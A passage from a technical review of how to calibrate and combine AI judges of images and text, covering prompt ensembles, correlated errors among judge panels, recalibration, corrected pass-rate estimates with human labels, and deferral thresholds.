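| Plain average | 15 | 0.624 | 0.109 | 0.743 | 0.163 |
| Recalibrated single prompt | 1 | 0.546 | 0.042 | 0.680 | 0.133 |
| Recalibrated average | 15 | 0.566 | 0.049 | 0.651 | 0.097 |

On the benchmark that supplied the labels, one recalibrated prompt had a lower NLL than the recalibrated average for all seven models. On the other benchmark, the recalibrated average was better for six of them. An ensemble may therefore be worth its extra calls when the images being judged differ from the labelled ones, though two benchmarks are weak evidence for a general rule. The labelled set was also hundreds of times larger than the samples for MMB, so the single prompt might not do as well with only 20 labels.

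The plain average of the probabilities, which needs no labels, had a lower NLL than the best of the 15 uncorrected wordings in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, even though Weng and colleagues used the test labels to pick that wording. Ensembles of three wordings typically achieved 60% of the improvement, and ensembles of seven achieved 83%. They also tried 12 other ways of combining the answers without labels, including medians and averages of the raw scores, but the plain average had the lowest NLL in 12 of the 14 combinations.

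Beating the individual wordings is a weak test, however, because the typical wording had a higher NLL than a constant prediction of 0.5 in every combination. The share of unsafe images in the training data is a better constant prediction, and the plain average beat it for six of seven models on UnsafeBench but for only two on HoliSafe-Bench.

The study didn't test BPE or MMB, but its results suggest a problem with BPE. With 8,109 labels, BPE would put practically all its weight on the wording with the lowest NLL in training. Weng and colleagues report the results of that wording, and the plain average had a lower NLL in all 14 combinations. For Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the selected wording was worse than chance at telling unsafe images from safe ones. It was selected because its many mistakes were less confident than those of the other wordings. When every wording is badly overconfident,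 a high likelihood can be due more to less extreme confidence than to better judgments, so near-equal weights are safer than putting almost all the weight on one wording.

Equal-weight averages have become a common baseline. For example, *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), a study of confidence in models that answer questions about images, includes an average over the original question and ten paraphrases among its baselines.

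### Searching for a better prompt

A developer can also use the labels to write a better instruction. Pan, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, automate this with a method called BLPO. In the usual automated approach, the judge grades some labelled cases, and a second model revises the instruction based on the judge's mistakes. Images make this difficult, because models get worse at reasoning about a set of more than about five to ten images. *UniAPO*, a method for tasks such as describing videos, addresses the same problem.

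BLPO replaces the images with written descriptions. A general caption would often leave out the flaw that matters, so the method also searches for a good instruction for writing the descriptions. Each round has two parts:

1. The second model, OpenAI's o3, proposes several description instructions. For each one, it reads the resulting descriptions of up to ten misjudged images and revises the judging instruction. BLPO keeps the description instruction whose revision lowers the judge's error the most.
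2. It uses the descriptions from that instruction to update the judging instruction, and the next round begins.

If $p$ is the current judging instruction, $p'$ the revision that results from description instruction $q$, and $\ell$ the judge's error on a case, the score of $q$ over a batch of $m$ cases is

$$\text{score}(q; p) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl[\ell(f(x_i; p), y_i) - \ell(f(x_i; p'), y_i)\bigr],$$

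where $f$ is the judge's verdict. The search ran for at most five rounds, with 100 to 200 labelled cases per task. The table gives accuracy before and after.

| Task | Test cases | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the image safe? (UnsafeBench) | 110 | 67% → 82% | 65% → 84% | 69% → 90% |
| Does it match the caption? (SeeTRUE) | 200 | 75% → 82% | 75% → 77% | 76% → 80% |
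| How well does it match? (ImageReward) | 140 | 25% → 34% | 29% → 36% | 22% → 35% |
| How natural does it look? (AGIN) | 100 | 8% → 14% | 21% → 28% | 30% → 38% |

The gains on safety are large, but the starting instruction was a single line, "Is this ad image safe or unsafe?", which doesn't define "unsafe". A careful person could probably have improved it by hand. With test sets this small, the gains of two to four points on SeeTRUE could be due to chance. On the naturalness task, each of the five scores appeared equally often in the test set, so a judge that always gave the same score would be right 20% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL was still below 20% after the search, and a rival method, TextGrad, got it to 22%.

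The descriptions did contribute. In a separate comparison with Llama 4 Scout, accuracy on UnsafeBench was 76% with a fixed request to describe the image in detail and 82% when BLPO also optimised that request. *Multimodal Prompt Optimization* (2025) extends the search to prompts that can include images or other media as well as text.

Pan and colleagues measured neither calibration nor the performance of a prompt ensemble, so their results can't be compared directly with MMB's. A prompt search needs many calls up front and then one call per case, while an ensemble of ten wordings needs ten calls for every case. A prompt found by search can also be one of the wordings in an ensemble.

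Optimised instructions could make a judge's confidence harder to interpret. BLPO's instruction for naturalness includes the rule "When uncertain between two adjacent scores, choose the lower one." This may reduce the overrating of bad images that earlier studies found. But a judge that is uncertain between 3 and 4 and follows the rule should answer 3 with a high probability, so its token probabilities would no longer show that uncertainty. Anyone who plans to use the confidence should measure calibration again after optimising the instructions.

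## Correlation studies: why many votes can carry little information

The classic argument for asking several judges is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time and a majority of nine is right 90.1% of the time.

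If the nine voters all make the same mistakes, however, the majority makes them too and stays at 70%. Real judges fall somewhere in between. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents this with a score for each judge $j$ on each question, made of a part $U$ that all judges share and a part $\xi_j$ of its own:

$$Z_j = \sqrt{r}\,U + \sqrt{1-r}\,\xi_j.$$

Both parts follow a standard normal distribution, and the judge errs when $Z_j$ is below a threshold $\tau$ set to match its error rate. In a very large panel the individual parts cancel out, so on a two-way choice the majority errs when $\sqrt{r}\,U$ is below $\tau$. This has probability $\Phi(\tau/\sqrt{r})$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. If each judge has a 30% error rate and $r = 0.6$, even a very large panel errs about 25% of the time.

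### The effective number of votes

To measure shared error, write a 1 for each question a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right. The correlation between two judges' lists is their error correlation. If a panel of $k$ judges has a mean error correlation of $\bar\phi$ and each judge's errors have variance $v$, the variance of the panel's average error is

$$\frac{v}{k}\bigl[1 + (k-1)\bar\phi\bigr].$$

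A panel of $n$ independent judges would have a variance of $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

For nine judges with a mean error correlation of 0.391,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18.$$

Five judges already provide 1.95 votes. As the panel grows, the number approaches $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6, and never exceeds it. (The value of $r$ in the earlier example corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.39.)

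### Nine judges from seven families

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), a text-only study of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. One hundred people labelled each question, and the majority label counted as correct.

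Kohli also simulated a panel of independent voters with the same strengths and weaknesses as the judges. Kohli sorted the questions into three levels of human disagreement and, for each combination of level and correct label, measured how often each judge gave each answer. The simulation then drew the nine votes separately from those frequencies. The last column of the table shows a further test on RewardBench, where the judges picked the better of two written answers.

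| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On the three inference sets, the real panel scored 8 to 22 points lower than the simulated one. It beat its best member only on MNLI, by a margin of 0.2 points that is within the noise. Removing a judge from the MNLI panel raised its accuracy in six of nine cases.

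Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI questions, and that answer was correct 90.9% of the time. If equally accurate judges had made independent errors, their unanimous answers would have been correct more than 99.9% of the time.

The result held when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or raised the temperature, with 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94. Every judge received the new prompt, so the tests show that the overlap between models doesn't depend on one wording, but they don't measure the overlap between two wordings given to the same model.

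Nine effective votes is too high a standard, because even people who answer independently tend to get the same hard questions wrong. When Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each question, they were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. The simulated panel is also a demanding standard, because the simulation assumes that all questions with the same level of disagreement are equally hard for a given judge. Using ten levels of disagreement instead of three explained 13.5% of the gap on MNLI and up to about a third on the other sets.

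Some of the shared errors are also debatable. Of the 51 MNLI questions that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the set where people disagreed most. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

### Larger panels

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) put the same kinds of question to 32 models. By Kohli's measure, the panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes, no more than the panel of nine judges was worth.

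They also compared the panel's vote shares with the human ones. If 60% of people choose one label and 30% another, a good panel should split roughly the same way. The 32 judges matched the human shares about as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels would, and doubling the panel would add at most about 0.1 to that number. This comparison is more relevant to calibration than the count based on right and wrong answers, because a panel does well on it by being divided when people are.

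Choosing different judges for the panel helped more. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with judges whose errors overlapped less. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, although the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd on their own. They tried thousands of panels on the same questions they used to measure the gain, so some of this improvement may be luck.

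### Panels of multimodal judges

The evidence on images is more limited but supports the same conclusion. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), three multimodal judges and a group of people judged which image in each of 60 generated pairs expressed a value more strongly, or whether the two were about the same. The judges agreed with one another on 74% of comparisons, and the people on 54%. Yet agreement beyond chance (kappa) between the judges' majority and the human majority was only 0.15, half that of the best single judge.

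The judges all tended not to declare ties. The human majority rated 30 pairs about the same, while the judges' majority did so for only five. When most people preferred one image, the judges' majority chose it in 22 of 30 cases. Adding a fourth judge with the same tendency would have made the panel look more consistent without making it more accurate.

Judges can also miss the same flaws as the model that selected the images. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a multimodal model picked the best of 16 generated images, and three judges from two model families checked its choices. All three accepted a far larger share of its wrong picks than of the wrong images from a generator improved by reinforcement learning. The selecting model probably favoured images whose flaws such models tend to miss. The neglect of blacked-out images described earlier could cause similar shared errors, since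 many different judges had that fault.

Some multimodal panels do work. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), a committee of judges marked the parts of image descriptions that the image didn't support. When a passage counted only if at least two judges marked it, the committee did better than any single judge on both overall measures in all four languages. Some judges caught errors that others missed. Adding detectors that read a model's internal activations brought no overall gain, because their errors were highly correlated with the committee's. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, pooling three judges' probabilities widened the prediction intervals, probably because of overfitting as well as overlap between the judges.

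### Weighting the judges

A majority vote treats all judges alike. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979 for combining the opinions of human observers, instead estimates how reliable each judge is, and it needs no correct labels. It describes judge $j$ by a table $\theta_j(c, v)$, the probability that the judge answers $v$ when the correct label is $c$. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional label.
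2. From the provisional labels, estimate every judge's table and the share $\pi_c$ of items with each label.
3. Use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each label given the votes $v_1, \dots, v_k$:

$$P(y=c \mid v_1,\dots,v_k) \;\propto\; \pi_c \prod_{j=1}^{k} \theta_j(c, v_j).$$

4. Treat these probabilities as the new provisional labels and repeat steps 2 and 3 until they settle.

The product in step 3 assumes that the judges err independently once the correct label is fixed. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time, two labels are equally common, and all three judges answer A. The formula gives A a probability of

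$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} = 0.985.$$

If the three judges are copies of one another, their unanimous verdicts are right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge's. For judges that are neither identical nor fully independent, *LLMs as a Jury* (Ning Liu, 2026) models shared error by letting questions vary in difficulty. Under that model, with an error correlation of 0.5, 88% of the three judges' unanimous verdicts are right.

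Shared errors also distort the estimates in step 2. When most judges give the same wrong answer, that answer becomes the provisional label, so those judges look reliable and a judge that answered correctly looks unreliable. On Kohli's MNLI questions, Dawid–Skene was right 70.7% of the time, slightly worse than the majority vote. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed 10.5% of the gap to the simulated panel.

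Kohli also weighted each judge's vote by its accuracy on questions with known labels. This raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2% and left it unchanged on the other sets. The small effect is unsurprising because the judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged from 64% to 72%, and weights that similar rarely change a majority.

The paper's conclusion that no weighting can overcome the correlation is stronger than its results support. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting, and it would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Identifying that judge requires human labels, but so does weighting by accuracy.

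Another approach is to model the shared errors. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assume that judges' scores reflect both the quality of an answer and hidden influences such as its length. Their method starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the scores, $\Theta$, and splits it into

$$\Theta = S - L.$$

The matrix $S$ has few non-zero entries and captures direct links between particular judges. The matrix $L$ captures a small number of hidden factors that each affect many judges. The simpler version of CARE treats the strongest factor in $L$ as quality and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow it.

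That choice fails if the judges agree more about something other than quality. In the bicycle example, if the judges' scores depended mostly on attractive light, CARE would measure lighting instead of quality. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest checking the choice against a small set of human ratings when this is a risk.

CARE did well on 12 text benchmarks with panels of 11 to 20 small models. It had the lowest error on all six scoring sets, and one of its two versions had the highest accuracy on five of the six classification and preference sets. Its headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to a majority vote on scores, which is a weak baseline. The reduction is about 9% relative to a plain average of the same scores. On one preference set, the simpler version of CARE was right only 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for the majority vote. Dawid–Skene was similarly erratic,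 and on another set it was right 55.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the majority vote. Kohli expects CARE to face the same limit as other methods, but didn't test it.

Panels can also combine ranges instead of votes. In the conformal consensus method introduced earlier, Lihui Liu averages the ends of several judges' prediction intervals, giving more weight to judges that tend to agree with the rest. Like Dawid–Skene, this is vulnerable when the majority shares an error. A final step is meant to correct for that. It uses a separate labelled sample to measure how far the human scores lie outside the averaged intervals, then widens all the intervals accordingly. In theory, this restores the chosen coverage whatever errors the judges share.

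The published results don't show the correction working as described, which should have brought coverage to about the 90% target. On one reasoning set, coverage was as low as 71.4% for the combined judges, compared with 72.2%, 72.0% and 69.7% for the three judges separately. Most of the combined results are similarly close to the average of the single ones.

### Average judges and best judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) helped make panels popular. It tested a panel of smaller models on six text datasets. The panel did better than a single large judge, cost less than a seventh as much, and showed less bias towards answers from its members' own model families.

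Kohli says that comparison was with the average judge, which would make the two studies compatible. The nine judges in Kohli's panel averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the majority vote beat the average judge by 4.5 points, even though it barely beat the best one. That gain is useful to a developer who has no labels to show which judge is best. *SLMJury* (2026), also text-only, tested every panel of three from its five strongest judges. All ten panels had accuracies between 88.8% and 89.6%, and the best panel beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points.

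### Several wordings of one prompt

The members of a prompt ensemble share a single model, so their errors should overlap more than those of different models. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SynthAVE*, using a text-only task. Seven models, each with three quite different prompts, judged whether a product description supported a claim such as "colour: silver". The mean error correlation was 0.53 between prompts on the same model and 0.34 between different models. All 21 combinations together were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

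One model with one prompt was right 88.0% of the time on average. Using three prompts raised this to 89.9%, but using three models with one prompt each raised it to 91.8% with the same number of calls. The full panel reached 95.2%, three points above the best single judge. This comparison was biased towards the panel, because for 89% of the products the reference label was a computer-generated label that the panel's majority had confirmed, so the majority was right by definition. This probably also makes the correlations too low, because a mistake shared by most judges could count as a correct answer.

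No comparable figure seems to exist for multimodal judges. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.906 between answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from different models, but its models were making rough numerical estimates, not judging. The next table shows what correlations in this range would mean for a prompt ensemble, with 0.7 as an assumed middle value.

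| Error correlation between wordings | 3 wordings | 10 wordings | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 1.5 votes | 1.7 votes | 1.9 votes |
| 0.7 | 1.2 votes | 1.4 votes | 1.4 votes |
| 0.9 | 1.1 votes | 1.1 votes | 1.1 votes |

A developer can estimate the correlation for a particular judge. If two wordings have the same error rate $\varepsilon$ on a two-way choice and give different verdicts on a share $d$ of the pairs, their error correlation is

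$$\phi = 1 - \frac{d}{2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

If two wordings each have an error rate of 20%, their errors have a correlation of 0.69 when they disagree on 10% of pairs and 0.38 when they disagree on 20%. Only the error rate requires human labels. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording the instruction made 25 text-only judges less consistent on all four of its tasks, even after allowing for random variation between identical calls. Rewording therefore changes answers, but the changes needn't be independent. Li and colleagues reordered the answer options for one judge at a time. In 86 of 91 cases, that judge's new answers remained more closely tied to the other judges' errors than if its answers had changed at random at the same rate.

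The large gain in accuracy Slyman and colleagues got by averaging ten wordings is compatible with these low numbers. Their ensemble, like Kohli's panel, beat its average member but not its best. An ensemble can do that by outvoting a few bad wordings, even if the good ones lead to nearly the same mistakes.

### Better calibration with the same accuracy

An ensemble can improve calibration without correcting any verdicts, because it only has to lower its confidence in the doubtful ones. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of pictures and always reports a confidence of 0.95. On 80 pairs, every prompt wording gives the same verdict, which is right for 72 of them. On the other 20, 60% of the wordings favour one picture and the rest favour the other, and the majority verdict is right for 10.

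A single wording is right on 82 pairs on average, and so is the ensemble. The single wording's calibration gap is 0.95 − 0.82 = 0.13. The ensemble still reports 0.95 on the 80 unanimous pairs, but on the divided pairs its averaged probability is

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.59.$$

Its ECE is therefore

$$0.8 \times |0.95 - 0.90| + 0.2 \times |0.59 - 0.50| = 0.058,$$

less than half the single wording's. The ensemble has learned nothing new about which picture is better, but its confidence now shows which 20 verdicts a person should check.

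Kohli's panel was also more accurate when it was unanimous, with 90.9% accuracy on unanimous questions and 63.1% on the rest. Ning Liu found that repeated samples from one model can be better calibrated than a panel of different, equally accurate models, even though the samples produce a less accurate majority. Agreement doesn't reveal mistakes that all the wordings share, such as the eight wrong verdicts on unanimous pairs in the example.

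## Using human labels: correcting scores, estimating averages and deferring cases

Human labels can reveal mistakes that the judge makes under every wording of a prompt. They show how often the judge errs, though not which new verdicts are wrong. A developer can use this information to make the judge's confidence more accurate, to correct an average over many images, or to decide which cases a person should check.

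### Recalibrating each verdict

The simplest form of recalibration is temperature scaling. For a two-way choice, let $z = l_A - l_B$ be the difference between the judge's raw scores for the two letters. Temperature scaling divides this difference by a constant $T$:

$$p_T(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}.$$

The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on the labelled sample. A value above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5, and a value below 1 pushes it away. (This $T$ has no effect on how the judge generates its answer, unlike the sampling temperature.)

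Suppose a judge reports only two levels of confidence on 63 labelled pairs.

| Reported confidence | Pairs | Right | Accuracy | Confidence with $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 33 | 30 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The best $T$ for this sample is almost exactly 2. Halving $z$ takes the square root of the odds, so odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1, and odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1. The ECE on these pairs falls from 0.11 to nearly zero and the NLL from 0.55 to 0.46. The judge is still right on 50 of the 63 pairs, because halving $z$ changes no verdicts.

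A developer without token probabilities can compute $z$ as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the model's stated confidence or the share of its repeated answers that agree. Capping $p$ below 1 keeps $z$ finite.

Platt scaling has two constants:

$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}.$$

Temperature scaling is the special case where $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. The constant $b$ corrects a general bias towards one answer, such as position bias. With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.4$, a probability of 0.6 for the first image becomes about 0.5, and any weaker preference for the first image becomes a preference for the second. This correction is the same for every pair, whereas asking the judge in both orders measures the bias on each pair.

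Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular formula. It looks for the function $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \bigl(g(p_i) - o_i\bigr)^2$$

on the labelled sample, on the sole condition that $g$ never decreases. As before, $p_i$ is the confidence in a verdict and $o_i$ is 1 if the verdict is right. The algorithm starts with the accuracy at each level of confidence and merges neighbouring levels that are in the wrong order. If verdicts at 0.7 are right 70% of the time and the same number of verdicts at 0.8 are right 60% of the time, both levels become 0.65. This flexibility is risky with few labels. If the judge's five most confident verdicts all happen to be right, they get a probability of 1, and a single later mistake at that level makes the NLL infinite.

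If the judge gave image A a higher probability in one pair than in another, none of these methods can reverse that order, because each applies one non-decreasing function to the probability (assuming $a$ is positive). Isotonic regression may make the two probabilities equal. The constant $b$ can still flip verdicts near 0.5 and change which verdicts are the most confident. With five possible scores instead of two answers, temperature scaling keeps each item's most likely score but can change how the items rank by confidence.

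A prompt ensemble can reorder cases because each wording adds a new answer from the judge. The methods also differ in what they need:

| Method | Calls per case | Human labels | What the judge must return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature or Platt scaling | 1 | A few dozen or more | Any numerical confidence |
| Isotonic regression | 1 | Preferably hundreds | Any numerical confidence |
| Equal-weight ensemble | 1 per wording | None | Verdicts or probabilities |
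| BPE | 1 per wording | 5 to 50 in the image experiment | Probabilities for every wording |
| MMB | 1 per wording | 5 to 50 in the image experiment | Probabilities for every wording |

MMB also needs unlabelled images; Slyman and colleagues used 256 per group. Fitting the weights took only a second or two on a laptop, so nearly all the cost of an ensemble comes from calls to the model.

The label counts for recalibration are rough, but sampling error indicates the scale. If a judge is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 9 percentage points with 20 labels and 4 points with 100. Recalibrating with 20 labels can therefore easily leave a gap as large as MMB's ECE of 0.091. The recalibrated prompts in Weng and colleagues' safety experiment relied on thousands of labels.

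### Correcting a pass rate

Developers often want one figure for a whole generator, such as the share of its images that people would accept. If a judge passes 40% of the images, the true share depends on two error rates. The judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good images that it passes. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad images that it fails. If the true share of good images is $\theta$, the judge's pass rate is

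$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0),$$

because it passes some good images correctly and some bad ones by mistake. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%,

$$\theta = \frac{0.4 + 0.8 - 1}{0.8 + 0.9 - 1} = \frac{0.2}{0.7} = 28.6\%.$$

Out of 1,000 images, 286 would be good and the judge would pass 257 of them. It would also pass 143 of the 714 bad ones, for a total of 400.

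This judge's uncorrected pass rate is too high for generators whose true pass rate is below 67% and too low for those above it. It also shrinks the differences between generators, so a true difference of 10 points appears as 7.

The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to text-only judges and added a confidence interval, since the error rates are themselves estimates from a labelled sample. If people have labelled $m_0$ bad and $m_1$ good items, and the judge has graded $n$ others, the variance of the estimate is about

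$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

More calls to the judge shrink only the first term in the brackets. The factor in front of the brackets is about 2 for the judge above, but it would be 25 for a judge whose two rates added up to 1.2.

Suppose people label 200 random images from the generator, accepting 60 and rejecting 140. The judge passes 54 of the accepted images and 28 of the rejected ones, which gives the same error rates as before. If the judge then passes 40% of 1,000 further images, the corrected estimate is 28.6%, with a 95% margin of error of 8.6 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of only 6.3 points, so using the judge this way makes the estimate less precise.

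Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats the labels alone, assuming unlimited calls to the judge. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above 85%. At 85%, the correction matches the labels alone only when the true rate is near one half. At 90%, it beats them for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

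With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the Chatbot Arena votes as the labelled sample, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials for each of six chatbots. The intervals were wide, spanning 18 to 27 points.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct an average is to measure how far the judge's average is from the human one on the labelled sample, then apply that difference to the rest. This is prediction-powered inference. With $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled items, the estimate is

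$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - \hat{y}_j),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the judge's verdict or score and $y$ the human one. In the example, the judge passed 41% of the labelled images and people accepted 30%, so the judge was 11 points too high. Subtracting 11 from its 40% pass rate on the unlabelled images gives 29%. The same sum works for scores from 1 to 5. A judge that averages 4.2 on unlabelled images and is 0.5 too high on the labelled ones implies an average of 3.7.

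This plain version relies fully on the judge. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's average on unlabelled items} - \text{judge's average on labelled items}),$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average human label. With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the human labels, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the plain version. The variance is lowest at

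$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(y,\hat{y})}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(\hat{y})},$$

which is about 0.5 here. The judge passed one point more of the labelled images than of the others, a sign that the labelled sample was slightly better than average, so the estimate drops half a point from the human figure.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 40.0% | ±3.0 points |
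| 200 human labels alone | 30.0% | ±6.3 points |
| Error-rate correction | 28.6% | ±8.6 points |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | 29.0% | ±6.3 points |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 29.5% | ±5.1 points |

The margins of the last four rows assume a true rate of 28.6%. The uncorrected figure has the narrowest margin, and only its margin excludes the true rate. With the best weight, prediction-powered inference can't do worse than the human labels alone, apart from the small error in estimating the weight.

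Researchers are still refining both approaches. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into a single estimation step and lets them differ between kinds of output. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) covers estimates for subgroups, which may each have only a few labels.

### How many labels a judge can save

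Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any such correction can achieve. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and the human labels. Even with unlimited calls to the judge, $n$ human labels can be worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. For the judge in the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.42, so 200 labels are worth at most 343. With 1,000 judged images they are worth 306. The limit applies to every unbiased method that labels a random sample, and PPI++ reaches it.

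Dorner and colleagues then considered a judge no better than the model it assesses, meaning it agrees with the human labels no more often than the model succeeds. In that case $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed.

An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose 900 of a generator's 1,000 images are good and the judge agrees with people on 90% of the 1,000, so it makes 100 mistakes. The most informative judge with this agreement rate fails all 100 bad images and also fails 100 good ones. Half of its rejections are then wrong, $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. A judge that passes everything also agrees with people 90% of the time, but it saves no labels because it gives every image the same verdict.

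Agreement is an equally poor guide to score bias. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of images can overestimate one generator's pass rate by up to 10 points and underestimate another's by up to 10. Without a correction, its ranking of two generators is certain to be right only if their pass rates differ by more than 20 points.

In text-only tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that judges reduced the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when a strong judge assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the savings slightly. A judge can save more labels when grading is much easier than the task. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model it assesses, the limit doubles to a factor of four.

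*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* provides such a case for images. It gives human labels and a multimodal judge's verdicts for one image per prompt from a generator trained with reinforcement learning. People accepted 75.9% of the 398 images. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, passed 95.0% of the images people accepted and 18.8% of those they rejected, so it agreed with people on about 92%, well above the generator's success rate. Those figures give $\rho^2 \approx 0.59$, which means that adding the judge's verdicts can make a set of human labels worth at most about 2.5 times as many. A developer who would need 1,000 human labels for a precise estimate without the judge would still need at least 400 with it.

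Image benchmarks often check their judge against people. *KnowVis* (2026), a test of world knowledge in image generators, compared its judge with human labels on 480 images, about 80 from each of six generators. It also had people correct a further sample of 50 to see how much the judge's errors mattered. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) reports rank correlations between its judge's and expert reviewers' rankings of 18 generators. Correcting those 18 generators' scores would take human labels on individual images.

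### Deferring uncertain cases

Deferral suits a developer who needs a reliable verdict on every case. The judge's verdict stands if its confidence reaches a threshold $t$, and a person decides the rest. Coverage is the share of cases above the threshold, and selective error is the judge's error rate on those cases alone. With $p_i$ and $o_i$ as before,

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{\#\{i : p_i \ge t\}}{N}, \qquad \text{error}(t) = \frac{\#\{i : p_i \ge t,\ o_i = 0\}}{\#\{i : p_i \ge t\}}.$$

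Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises the error rate too. An error-coverage curve plots error rate against coverage. It ends at full coverage, where the judge defers no cases and the error rate is its ordinary one.

Slyman and colleagues plotted these curves for image preferences with ten prompt wordings and 5 to 50 labels. MMB had the lowest error across coverage levels, and its curve varied least between random choices of labels and wordings. At full coverage, it beats the best single prompt only by their small difference in accuracy. The curve depends only on the order of the verdicts by confidence, so temperature scaling would not change the single prompt's curve or reduce any advantage MMB has here. MMB's better calibration separately helps users know what threshold produces a given error.

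The obvious way to choose a threshold is to take the lowest one that meets the target on the labelled sample. This often fails on new cases, because a threshold can meet the target by luck. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, avoid this by requiring stronger evidence. The user sets a maximum error $\alpha$ and an acceptable chance $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. The procedure is:

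1. Start with a strict threshold. Count the labelled cases above it, $n$, and the judge's errors among them, $k$.
2. Find the highest true error rate that is still plausible given those counts:

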